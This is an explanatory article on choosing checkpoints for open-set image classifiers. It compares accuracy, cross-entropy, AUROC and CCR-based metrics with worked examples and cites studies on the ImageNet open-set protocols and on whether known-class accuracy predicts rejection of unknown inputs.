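# Choosing a checkpoint for classifiers that must label known inputs and reject unknown ones

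## The task, the data and the choice of a checkpoint

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers mostly match the labels. In use, the network also receives pictures of things that are not on the list. In an example from *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a tool that has learned five skin diseases may assign a sixth to one of the five. In open-set classification, also called open-set recognition, the system must avoid such errors by correctly labelling inputs from the classes it was trained on, the known classes, and rejecting everything else as unknown.

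Training produces many versions of the same network, and the one kept is usually the most accurate on the known classes. That accuracy does not measure how well the network rejects unknown inputs. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the version with the highest accuracy on known plankton, then used it to reject unfamiliar organisms and debris. On Baltic Sea images from outside its ten known classes, the network's average confidence was 0.71, and its confidence exceeded 0.90 on 28.0% of those images. Chen and colleagues report only on the version they kept, so another might have done no better, but their selection step could not have identified one that did.

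### From an image to a label or a rejection

The standard chain of computation has four steps, which Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, set out in order. The network turns the image into a list of numbers, its deep features. A last layer combines the features into one number per known class, the logit, and a higher logit means a better fit to that class. Logits can take any value, so a function named softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

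pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)]

In the formula, zₖ is the logit of class k, pₖ is the resulting probability and K is the number of known classes. The fourth step compares the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax score, with a threshold θ. If the score is at least θ, the output is the class with the largest probability; otherwise, it is "unknown".

Suppose there are three known classes and an image produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The system labels the image "class 1" if θ = 0.7 but rejects it if θ = 0.9, even though class 1 is still the most probable class.

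The scheme relies on softmax spreading the probability for an unfamiliar image over all the classes. Sometimes this happens, as when logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give a maximum of only 0.40. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −1, −3 and −4 give the same maximum, 0.844, as logits of 4, 2 and 1, even though the image fits none of the classes well. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, trace this objection to early work on handwriting recognition. They also point out that softmax by construction cannot return "none of these". Its outputs must add to 1, so the maximum can never fall below 1/K. Some systems therefore threshold a different score, such as the largest logit, but keep the rest of the decision rule.

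### Neighbouring tasks with similar names

Much of the research on rejection is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In the narrow sense, OOD detection means deciding only whether an input belongs to any known class, without assigning it a label. For example, a detector could accept every dog photograph as known without distinguishing beagles from bassets.

Usage is not settled, though. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reserve the name "novelty detection" for deciding only whether an input is known. They treat OOD detection as largely interchangeable with open-set recognition, and they add that it should not harm accuracy on the known classes. In their view, the two differ mainly in their benchmarks. Open-set researchers usually divide the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, while OOD researchers take their unknowns from other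 datasets. A later survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), also identifies the benchmark setup as the main difference. The name a paper uses is therefore a poor guide to the task it measures. It is more useful to check whether the reported number depends on the labels of the accepted inputs, because a score for the yes-or-no decision alone does not.

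"OOD performance" can also mean accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes. For example, a classifier should label a dog in fog or a drawing of a dog as "dog", not reject it. Researchers call such a change of appearance covariate shift and the arrival of new classes semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) tests the two separately. For covariate shift, it uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, altered counterparts of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For semantic shift, it uses classes that the original training set lacks. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) makes the same distinction, under the names "OOD generalization" and "OOD detection".

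In an experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), training a network to give uncertain answers on outlier images improved its detection of new classes in most tests but reduced its accuracy on shifted images of the old classes. A checkpoint chosen for its "OOD accuracy" on shifted images may therefore be worse at rejecting new classes. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) define the task as detecting whether an image differs semantically from the training classes. They treat low-level changes to the image and uncertainty in the model as separate matters.

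### Checkpoints, early stopping and two kinds of metric

Training passes through the same images many times, and each full pass is called an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training, usually at the end of an epoch. Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther (2022) trained each of their networks for 120 epochs in *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, so each run offered up to 120 candidate checkpoints. At the early checkpoints the network has learned too little, and by the late ones it may have overfitted, meaning it has adapted to incidental details of the training images and does worse on new ones.

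To choose a checkpoint, engineers compute a validation metric after each epoch on images not used to adjust the weights, and keep the checkpoint with the best value. Early stopping applies the same idea during training by ending the run once the metric has not improved for a set number of epochs. The term also covers finishing the run and then going back to the best epoch.

A test metric, by contrast, reports how well the chosen network performs on a third set of images after the choice is final. If a team picked the best of 120 checkpoints by test score and then published that score, it would tend to be too high, because it would partly reflect luck on those particular images. A test report can show a whole curve and let readers look at the part that concerns them, but a selection rule needs a single number to rank the 120 checkpoints. Palechor and colleagues separate selection from testing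 in open-set work and propose their own validation metric, the confidence score γ, which combines known samples with samples from outside the known classes.

A study can also use the same epoch for every network instead of selecting a checkpoint for each. Bisgin and colleagues found no validation metric that suited every training method in their comparison, so they used the network after epoch 120 in every case, which kept the methods comparable. They report little overfitting on any validation metric they computed, which lowers the risk of this approach, but an earlier epoch might still have performed better.

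Choosing the threshold θ also requires validation data. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) tries a range of thresholds on a validation set that contains both known samples and stand-ins for unknown ones, then applies the chosen threshold in a separate test. This choice is separate from the choice of checkpoint, and a good checkpoint can still perform badly at a bad threshold.

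### Known, negative and unknown samples

Dhamija and colleagues divide the set of all possible classes into a finite number of known classes and an infinite remainder. Engineers can collect a few classes from the remainder in advance and use them as examples of what to reject. Dhamija and colleagues call these "known unknowns" and call the classes that nobody collected "unknown unknowns". Palechor and colleagues judged the first term more confusing than helpful and wrote "negative" instead. In their vocabulary, a negative sample comes from outside the known classes but is available during training or validation, while an unknown sample comes from a class that appears only in the test or in use.

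| Kind of sample | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | yes | yes | yes, new images |
| Negative | yes, if the training method uses them | yes | yes, new images of the same classes |
| Unknown | no | no | yes |

The table follows the arrangement of Palechor and colleagues. Much of the difficulty in choosing a checkpoint comes from its last row. A validation metric can measure rejection only on negatives, but the people who deploy the network care about unknowns. Testing on both shows how far rejection of negatives carries over to unknowns.

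Other papers divide their data in a similar way but use different names. Chen and colleagues, for example, separate "validation unknown" categories from "test unknown" categories. By the definitions above, only the test categories are unknown, because any class used to choose a checkpoint or a threshold is a negative class.

### CCR, FPR and the OSCR curve

At any threshold, an open-set classifier can fail in two ways that matter separately. It can lose known samples, by rejecting them or by giving them the wrong label, and it can accept samples that it should reject. Dhamija and colleagues measure each with its own rate:

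CCR(θ) = (known samples with the right label and a score above θ) / (all known samples)

FPR(θ) = (unknown samples with a score above θ) / (all unknown samples)

CCR stands for correct classification rate and FPR for false positive rate. On validation data, negatives replace unknowns in the FPR formula. The two rates have separate denominators, so adding ten times as many unknown samples of the same kind would not by itself change either rate much.

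Take five known samples with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The network labels all of them correctly except the one at 0.80. Take also four unknown samples with scores of 0.85, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.45. Lowering the threshold step by step gives these values:

| Threshold θ | Correct and accepted | CCR | Unknowns accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
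| 0.55 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.42 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve plots CCR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold, with high thresholds on the left and low ones on the right. The mislabelled sample at 0.80 doesn't add to CCR at any threshold, though it would count towards a curve that included every accepted known sample.

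At the far right end of the curve, the system accepts every sample. A known sample then counts as correct whenever its label is right, so CCR equals known-class accuracy, which is 0.8 in the example. Bisgin and colleagues make this point when they call closed-set accuracy, their term for known-class accuracy, identical to CCR at an FPR of 1. Strictly, the two are equal only at the end of the curve. At θ = 0.42 the example already has an FPR of 1 but still rejects a correctly labelled known sample with a score of 0.40, so the curve rises vertically from 0.6 to 0.8 before it ends. Selecting a checkpoint by known-class accuracy thus means comparing networks only at the point where they reject nothing.

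Most applications operate near the other end, where the FPR is low. When a person has to check each accepted case, every false positive adds work, so Palechor and colleagues concentrate on low FPR values. They draw the horizontal axis on a logarithmic scale, on which the range from 0.001 to 0.01 is as wide as the range from 0.1 to 1. Some curves stop before the left edge of the plot. If a network gives 2% of the unknown samples a score that the computer stores as exactly 1, no threshold can reject those samples and still accept anything, and the curve has no usable point below an FPR of 0.02. Researchers also summarise each curve with a single number, such as the area under it, which is harder when the curves differ in length.

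### Three ways to train the network

Palechor and colleagues compare three training methods that share one loss function, the quantity that training reduces. For each image there is a target vector t, which states the ideal output, and the loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −[w₁ t₁ log p₁ + w₂ t₂ log p₂ + …]

The sum runs over all the network's outputs, and each w is a weight for a class. The methods differ in their target vectors, in their weights and in whether negatives take part. With four known classes, the targets look like this:

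| Method | Outputs | Target for an image of class 2 | Target for a negative image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | none: no negatives in training |
| Background class | 5 | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Entropic open-set | 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

Plain softmax is ordinary classifier training, and rejection comes in only afterwards, through the threshold.

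The background-class method puts all negatives into one extra class. Palechor and colleagues still compute the score from the known classes alone. The extra class affects this score indirectly, because all the probabilities add up to 1 and a high background probability leaves little for the known classes. One class with tens of thousands of negatives would outweigh the rest in training, so they weight each class in inverse proportion to its size. In the smallest of their datasets, described below, a negative image gets about 1/33 of the weight of an average known image. They suspect this weighting was too drastic.

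Entropic open-set training, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced, has no extra class. It trains the network to give every known class equal probability on a negative image, because the loss for such an image is lowest at that output. With four classes the lowest loss is log 4, or about 1.39, while an output of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) gives a loss of about 3.46. Unlike a background class, the entropic method does not require the features of dissimilar negatives to gather in one region of the feature space.

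How much this helps depends on the data. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as negatives, and tested it on Devanagari characters as unknowns. At an FPR of 0.01, the CCR was 7.8% for plain softmax, 75.3% with a background class and 95.8% with entropic training. At an FPR of 0.1, the results were closer, at 90.1%, 93.1% and 97.9%. The methods ranked differently with a larger network for ten classes of small colour photographs, when the unknowns were pictures of house numbers. At an FPR of 0.01, the CCR was 46.0% for plain softmax, 48.0% with a background class and 42.8% with entropic training.

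### The three ImageNet protocols

Tests that use digits and tiny photographs are easy, so Palechor and colleagues built three larger ones, the protocols P1, P2 and P3, from the 1,000 classes of the 2012 ImageNet recognition contest. They used WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, to control how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes |
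|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dog classes | 67 classes of other four-legged animals | 166 non-animal classes |
| P2 | 30 hunting-dog classes | 31 other hunting-dog classes | 55 classes of other four-legged animals |
| P3 | 151 mixed classes of animals, plants and objects | 97 classes from the same mixture | 164 classes from the same mixture |

In P1 the network has to tell apart 116 kinds of dog, which is hard, and reject things like bagels and fire engines, which should be easy. Palechor and colleagues regard P1 as suitable for testing OOD detection methods. P3's known classes differ more from one another, so they are easier to tell apart, but its unknowns are harder to reject because they are closely related to the known classes. For example, the Chihuahua is a known class, the Japanese spaniel a negative one and the Pekinese an unknown one. P2 is between the two in difficulty and is small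 enough for trying out many settings. Its 55 unknown classes, described as "other four-legged animals", include eight breeds of toy dog as well as wolves, bears and zebras, so some are much closer to the known hunting dogs than others.

The protocols differ in how close the negatives are to the known classes and the unknowns. In P1, the negatives are animals other than dogs, which places them between the known classes and the unknowns. In P2, they are mostly closer to the known classes than the unknowns are, and in P3 all three groups come from the same families. Palechor and colleagues deliberately kept the negatives fairly close to the known classes because very distant negatives had done little to teach rejection in earlier experiments.

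The training and validation sets for the known and negative classes are a random 80/20 split of the contest's training images. The test images, 50 per class, come from the contest's validation set, so files that ImageNet labels "validation" are test data in these protocols. For the known classes, P2 has 28,895 training images, 7,224 validation images and 1,500 test images. Its unknown test set has 2,750 images. At an FPR of 0.001, a network may accept only two of those 2,750, so the CCR at that point can depend on a couple of photographs. In P1 and P3, which have more than 8,000 unknown test images each, a network may accept eight.

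## What accuracy, loss and AUROC leave out

Suppose one training run for ten known classes produces two candidate checkpoints, A and B. We compare the maximum softmax scores that each assigns to the same five known and five unknown samples. In real validation, negatives would have to stand in for the unknowns. The scores here are invented.

| Samples | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Known, right label | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 |
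| Known, wrong label | 0.70 (true class: 0.10) | 0.50 and 0.45 (true class: 0.30 each) |
| Unknown | 0.995, 0.975, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 |

Checkpoint A gives high scores to almost everything, including three of the five unknowns. Checkpoint B makes more labelling errors and is less confident, but it scores four of the five unknowns below every known sample. The next table compares the two on known-class accuracy, cross-entropy, AUROC (the chance that a random known sample scores above a random unknown one) and CCR at three thresholds.

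| Measure | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Known-class accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Cross-entropy on known samples (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| CCR with no unknown accepted | 0% | 60% |
| CCR with one of five unknowns accepted | 40% | 60% |
| CCR with two of five unknowns accepted | 80% | 60% |

Checkpoint A rejects every unknown sample only at a threshold above 0.995, which also rejects every known sample. Checkpoint B rejects every unknown sample at a threshold just above 0.60 and still accepts its three correctly labelled samples. If two unknown samples can be accepted, the threshold for A can drop to just above 0.90, and all four of its correctly labelled samples pass. Lowering the threshold for B would not accept any more correctly labelled samples, because B mislabels the remaining known ones.

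The better checkpoint therefore depends on how many false acceptances the application can tolerate. Regardless of that limit, selecting by accuracy or cross-entropy gives A, and selecting by AUROC gives B.

### Known-class accuracy

Accuracy depends only on whether each known sample's true class has the highest output. It is unaffected by how high that output is or by the unknown samples. If the scores of all five unknowns in checkpoint B rose to 0.95, its accuracy would still be 60%, but its CCR with no unknown accepted would fall from 60% to zero.

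Bisgin and colleagues scored the outputs of one network, trained with plain softmax on P1, once with the maximum softmax score and once with the largest logit. Accuracy was 67.8% both times because the choice of score doesn't change any label. But at an FPR of 0.01 on unknown samples, the CCR was 31.9% with the softmax score and 50.3% with the logit. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* that most methods that rescore the outputs of a finished network take the label from the order of the logits. These methods change only the rejection score, so accuracy cannot be used to compare them.

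Accuracy also gives full credit for a correct label on a sample that the system then rejects, an objection Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) raise in *OpenAUC*. At the threshold that rejects all unknowns, checkpoint A also rejects its four correctly labelled samples, but its accuracy is still 80%. Accuracy and rejection may well improve together in real networks, though the metric does not ensure this.

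### Cross-entropy on the validation set

The other common choice is the training loss, computed on validation images. For plain softmax, this is the average of −log p over the known samples, where p is the probability of the true class. The five terms for checkpoint A are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 2.30, which average 0.48. For B they are 0.11, 0.16, 0.22, 1.20 and 1.20, which average 0.58.

Cross-entropy depends on confidence only for known samples. Raising B's confidence on the unknown samples to 0.95 would leave its loss at 0.58. A single sample can also decide the comparison. The one sample that A mislabels contributes 96% of A's total loss, and if A had given its true class a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.10, A's loss would be 0.94 and B would have the lower loss. B would be the better choice for a cautious application, but the unknown samples would not have affected that choice.

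Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint matters when every test sample belongs to a known class. They trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, using three different training losses, and recorded validation and test results after every epoch. For each rule, they computed the gap between the chosen checkpoint's test result and the best test result in the run. No rule was best in every case. When training ran to its full length, choosing by the target metric itself, such as accuracy, often left a gap no larger than choosing by a loss did. But when the same rule also ended training after 20 epochs without improvement, choosing by the target metric could leave the larger gap.

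These results give some support to selecting a checkpoint by the quantity one cares about, at least when all the checkpoints are available. In open-set classification, that quantity includes how well the classifier rejects unknown inputs, and Apicella and colleagues tested no metric that measures this.

Training with negatives partly solves this problem, because each negative sample then has a target and can be included in the validation loss. But how much rejection counts in the average depends on the share of negatives in the validation set. Losses also can't be compared across training methods. With ten known classes, for example, the lowest possible loss on a negative is 2.30 in entropic training but close to zero with a background class.

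### Accuracy with an extra class, and macro-F1

A direct way to include rejection in accuracy is to count "unknown" as an extra class to which every negative belongs. Palechor and colleagues think this metric, possibly with weights, might work well for the background-class method. It does not apply to networks trained with plain softmax or the entropic method, because they have no output for "unknown" and can never classify a negative correctly.

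If every image counts equally, a network that classified all of P2's validation set as unknown would reach 52% accuracy, because 7,949 of the 15,173 images are negatives.

Extra-class accuracy also measures a different decision from the one the system makes in use. Suppose a classifier gives a negative image a probability of 0.52 for background and 0.48 for one breed of dog. The image counts as correctly classified because background has the highest probability, but a system that accepts any image with a known-class score above 0.4 would label it as that breed.

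A threshold could supply the missing "unknown" answer for the other two training methods, but engineers would have to set it before choosing the checkpoint. Wang and colleagues discuss one metric that needs such a threshold, normalized accuracy, which is a weighted average of accuracy on known samples and accuracy on unknown ones. The right weight depends on how common unknown samples will be in use, which engineers generally do not know during training.

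Macro-F1 has similar problems and some of its own. For a single class,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of samples correctly assigned to the class, FP the number wrongly assigned to it and FN the number of its members assigned elsewhere. Macro-F1 is the average over all classes, so a small class counts as much as a large one.

Palechor and colleagues object to how open-set researchers use F1. Each class gets its own threshold, so the same sample can count as a member of two known classes and as unknown at once. Researchers tune these thresholds on the test set and often report only the highest F1. The calculation also requires a probability that a sample is unknown, which two of the three training methods don't provide. Finally, F1 treats "unknown" like any other class, although accepting an unknown sample can have quite different consequences from confusing two known classes.

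The complaint about thresholds is more about the procedure than the formula. A team could avoid it by using validation data to set one fixed threshold, but all classes would still be treated equally.

Some versions average over the known classes only, and Wang and colleagues prove that such a score can stay the same even when a system stops rejecting unknown inputs. Suppose one system mislabels ten dogs and correctly rejects exactly ten unknown images. A second system rejects those ten dogs and gives the ten unknown images the wrong labels that the dogs had. The second system rejects no unknown images, but its score is identical because every known class keeps the same TP, FP and FN. The proof requires at least as many wrong assignments to known classes as correct rejections, which Wang and colleagues consider a mild condition.

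### AUROC

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate (TPR), the share of known samples accepted with any label, against the FPR. If no scores are tied, the area equals the share of known–unknown pairs in which the known sample scores higher. For checkpoint A, no known sample outscores the unknown at 0.995, two outscore the one at 0.975, four outscore the one at 0.90, and all five outscore each of the last two. The known sample therefore scores higher in 16 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.64. For checkpoint B, it scores higher in 23 of 25, so the AUROC is 0.92.

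AUROC is useful for choosing a checkpoint because it needs no threshold and does not depend on the ratio of known to unknown samples. In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) use it as their primary metric, following what they describe as the established protocol. They also compare methods by CCR, because safety-critical uses depend on performance at low FPR.

However, AUROC doesn't measure whether known samples are labelled correctly. If checkpoint B mislabelled all five known samples, its AUROC would still be 0.92. FPR95, the share of unknown samples accepted at the threshold that keeps 95% of the known ones, doesn't measure this either.

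Van den Bergh and colleagues observed this kind of decline in networks trained to give negatives features close to zero. When the negatives closely resembled some known classes, training also shrank the features of those classes. On P3, these networks still had a good AUROC for separating known from unknown samples, but they became worse at telling the known classes apart.

In a smaller test on handwritten digits, some negative classes looked much like the digit 1 and others were often indistinguishable from a 9. For the networks with shrunken features, the CCR was between 58.1% and 88.7% on 1s, depending on the combination of methods, and above 96.7% on digits other than 1 and 9. Accuracy can reflect part of such a loss, but because it averages over all classes, it does not show that most of the loss comes from one class. Few researchers have examined how accuracy varies between classes,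 according to *GHOST* (2025), which introduces another method for rescoring network outputs.

Many papers report both accuracy and AUROC. *SASep* (2025), on recognising three-dimensional objects from point clouds, reports accuracy for the known classes and AUROC and FPR95 for rejection. Accuracy and AUROC together are more informative than either alone, but they do not determine the CCR. If checkpoint B had the same scores but its two mislabelled samples were those at 0.90 and 0.85 instead of those at 0.50 and 0.45, its accuracy would still be 60% and its AUROC 0.92, but its CCR with no unknown accepted would drop from 60% to 20%.

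Adding or multiplying the two numbers does not help. Wang and colleagues prove that for any system with both values below 1, there is a worse open-set classifier with the same sum and one with the same product. Neither the sum nor the product shows whether the correctly labelled samples are also the ones with high scores. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters by their signals, makes the same distinction between "score-level rejection" and "class-correct rejection" and reports a separate number for each.

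### AUROC and CCR on the same networks

AUROC also gives every part of the FPR axis the same weight, although many applications operate only at its far left. Bisgin and colleagues show the effect on P1 with the network from entropic open-set training. They compared several ways of scoring its outputs, including the largest logit (the maximum logit method) and OpenMax. OpenMax measures how far an image's deep features lie from the average features of each known class. It uses these distances to adjust the logits of the likeliest classes and to add one for "unknown", and then applies softmax. On the unknown test samples the results were:

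| Method | AUROC | CCR at FPR 0.001 | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.979 | 0.211 | 0.496 | 0.673 | 0.684 |
| OpenMax | 0.954 | 0.362 | 0.586 | 0.672 | 0.689 |

The maximum logit has a higher AUROC, but at an FPR of 0.001, OpenMax correctly labels and accepts about 880 more of the 5,800 known test images. Only about eight accepted unknown images determine the threshold at that FPR, so chance could have affected the size of the gap. At an FPR of 0.01, about 83 accepted unknown images determine the threshold, and OpenMax is still ahead by nine percentage points. The two are level by an FPR of 0.1.

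The part of the ROC curve below an FPR of 0.01 covers a hundredth of the axis, so it can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Even the largest possible lead there could not have offset the maximum logit's overall advantage of 0.025. Labeling errors may also cause part of the disagreement, since both methods mislabel nearly a third of the known samples. How much each cause contributes cannot be determined from the published values.

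The disagreement is weaker on negatives, which are all that a selection step could use. On P1's negative test images, the maximum logit beats OpenMax on AUROC (0.996 to 0.964) and on CCR at an FPR of 0.01 (0.662 to 0.627). OpenMax is ahead only at an FPR of 0.001 (0.385 to 0.377), where the threshold depends on about three images.

In all three protocols, the highest AUROC on both negatives and unknowns came from the maximum logit combined with one of the training methods. Bisgin and colleagues say it would be misleading to conclude from AUROC alone that the maximum logit is the best score for any open-set task, because the CCR values do not support that conclusion. They "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set evaluation.

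That verdict is harsh, because AUROC sometimes detects what accuracy misses. When they replaced the softmax score with the logit on the plain softmax network, AUROC on the unknowns rose from 0.881 to 0.969 and CCR also rose, while accuracy stayed the same. They also compared scoring methods, not checkpoints from one run, so their results show that AUROC can rank real systems in the wrong order for use at low FPR, but not how often it would do so with checkpoints.

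## Whether known-class accuracy predicts rejection anyway

Selecting checkpoints by known-class accuracy would do little harm if the networks that label known samples best also rejected unknown ones best. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze et al., ICLR 2022) makes the strongest case that they do. Later work has narrowed that claim, and a study that tracked rejection across epochs found that rejection can get worse while accuracy is still improving.

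### The evidence that accuracy and rejection rise together

Vaze and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network with plain softmax and with two versions of ARPL, an open-set method that scores an image by its distance from learned points representing what each class is not. In each dataset, they treated some classes as known and held back the rest as unknown. The datasets of handwritten digits, house numbers and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) each had six known classes and four unknown. TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, had 20 known and 180 unknown. They ran each experiment with five different divisions of the classes.

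Across these datasets and methods, the correlation between known-class accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. A correlation of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. Part of the correlation probably comes from differences in difficulty between the datasets, since digits are easy to label and to reject, while TinyImageNet is hard for both tasks.

A second experiment avoids that problem by always using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. Vaze and colleagues took trained networks from several architecture families and tested them on two sets of 1,000 other classes, one far from the known classes in ImageNet's hierarchy ("Easy") and one close to them ("Hard"). The correlation between known-class accuracy and rejection performance was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Within a single family, the ResNets, it was 1.00 and 0.99. A vision transformer,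 which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did not follow the trend, but it had already been trained on some of the supposedly unknown classes.

They then tried to improve rejection by improving accuracy. The next table gives their TinyImageNet results, using the largest logit as the score. Each row includes the changes from the rows above unless it replaces them, and the last column summarises the OSCR curve in one number.

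| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, learning rate lowered in steps | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| 200 epochs, learning rate lowered smoothly | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Stronger random alteration of training images | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Gradual increase of the learning rate at the start | 82.5% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
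| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

The learning rate sets how far each training step adjusts the weights. Label smoothing moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across all the settings tested. With the improved training, the ordinary classifier did about as well as the stronger version of ARPL trained with similar improvements, and their average AUROC over six benchmarks differed by 0.03 percentage points.

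Selecting by accuracy also worked here. Vaze and colleagues chose the strengths of the image alterations and label smoothing using only validation accuracy on known classes, and the resulting networks rejected unknown classes much better than the earlier ones.

Accuracy and AUROC did not rise in proportion, though. Label smoothing added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 points of AUROC, while training for 200 epochs instead of 100, with a new learning-rate schedule, added 13.4 points of accuracy and only 5.2 of AUROC. The rise in the last column is partly a direct result of higher accuracy, because CCR cannot exceed accuracy.

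### Why they might rise together

Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence are correct. With unlimited training data, cross-entropy is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier. They suppose that a network with fewer test errors is closer to perfect calibration, which would make its low confidence a better sign that something is wrong, such as the image belonging to a new class.

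The last step is the weak one, because calibration concerns only known samples. A network could be perfectly calibrated on ten known classes and still assign every picture from an eleventh to one of those ten with a probability of 0.99.

The other explanation concerns the length of an image's deep feature vector. A longer vector lowers the loss on a training image the network labels correctly, because it raises the right logit, but it risks a confident error on a doubtful image, so training favours short vectors for doubtful images. If the network treats unknown images like doubtful ones, they too get short vectors and low logits. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Vaze and colleagues found that the average length grew much more for known classes than for unknown ones during training. They suggest that stronger classifiers widen this gap.

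They also noticed that the relation looked less clear at very high accuracies. AUROC is close to its maximum there, which makes patterns hard to see, but they acknowledge that the relation itself may weaken.

### One architecture trained in 56 ways

A larger network may label and reject better simply because it is larger. If so, comparing different architectures would reveal little about the effect of training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) identifies this as a confounder in earlier studies, including that of Vaze and colleagues. Some studies also changed the set of known classes, and several covered only low to moderate accuracies or used only a few ways of scoring the outputs, mainly the maximum softmax score.

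They therefore kept the architecture (ResNet-50) and the known classes (ImageNet) fixed and varied the training. Their 56 networks include the original ResNet-50, networks trained on altered or blended images, networks that first learned features without labels, networks trained with modern high-accuracy recipes, and networks trained adversarially, that is, on images modified to fool them. They combined each network with 21 detectors, methods that compute a rejection score from a finished network. The unknown images came from eight datasets in four categories:

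- near: classes similar to those of ImageNet
- far: less similar material, such as textures and photographs of plants and animals
- extreme: handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing
- synthetic: artificial images that imitate faults such as sensor failure

Averaged over detectors and datasets, AUROC first rose with accuracy and then declined slightly. The turning point was near the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.19%. Krumpl and colleagues measured the relation with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and so does not assume a straight line. The correlation was 0.38 up to the turning point, −0.082 above it and 0.04 overall.

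The negative figure is too small to make high accuracy a warning sign. It suggests that, above the level of the original network, accuracy barely predicts rejection. The rise below that level may not apply to a conventional network that was trained for too short a time, because most of the networks there had adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and narrows the differences between logits.

The averages also hide large differences between detectors. The early rise was steep for the maximum softmax score and modest for scores based on distances between features. The later decline was sharp for ReAct, which clips unusually large activations, and absent for one of the detectors based on the network's outputs. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, meaning training techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training images too closely, such as blending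 two images into one. These techniques can compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown images overlap more in both.

Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the total variation in AUROC among the factors in their experiment. The category of unknown images accounted for 34.22%. The interaction between network and detector came second at 21.05%, well above the share of either factor alone. An interaction means that the best network depends on the detector, so a ranking of networks by accuracy, which is the same for every detector, cannot be right for all of them. Leaving out the near category, on which all the detectors performed poorly, raised the interaction's share to 33.4%.

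Their data also help to explain why the link between accuracy and AUROC is strongest for the maximum softmax score. If a is the accuracy, AUROC can be split exactly into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(right) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

AUROC(right) measures how well a score separates correctly labelled known samples from unknown ones, and AUROC(wrong) does the same for mislabelled known samples. For the maximum softmax score, the averages were 0.907 and 0.677. If both stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, overall AUROC would rise from 0.815 to 0.861, even though the score would separate neither group from the unknowns any better. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from the network's intermediate layers, both averages were 0.897, so the same gain in accuracy would not change overall AUROC.

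However, labelling errors do not fully explain the rise and fall. Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at correctly labelled and mislabelled samples separately.

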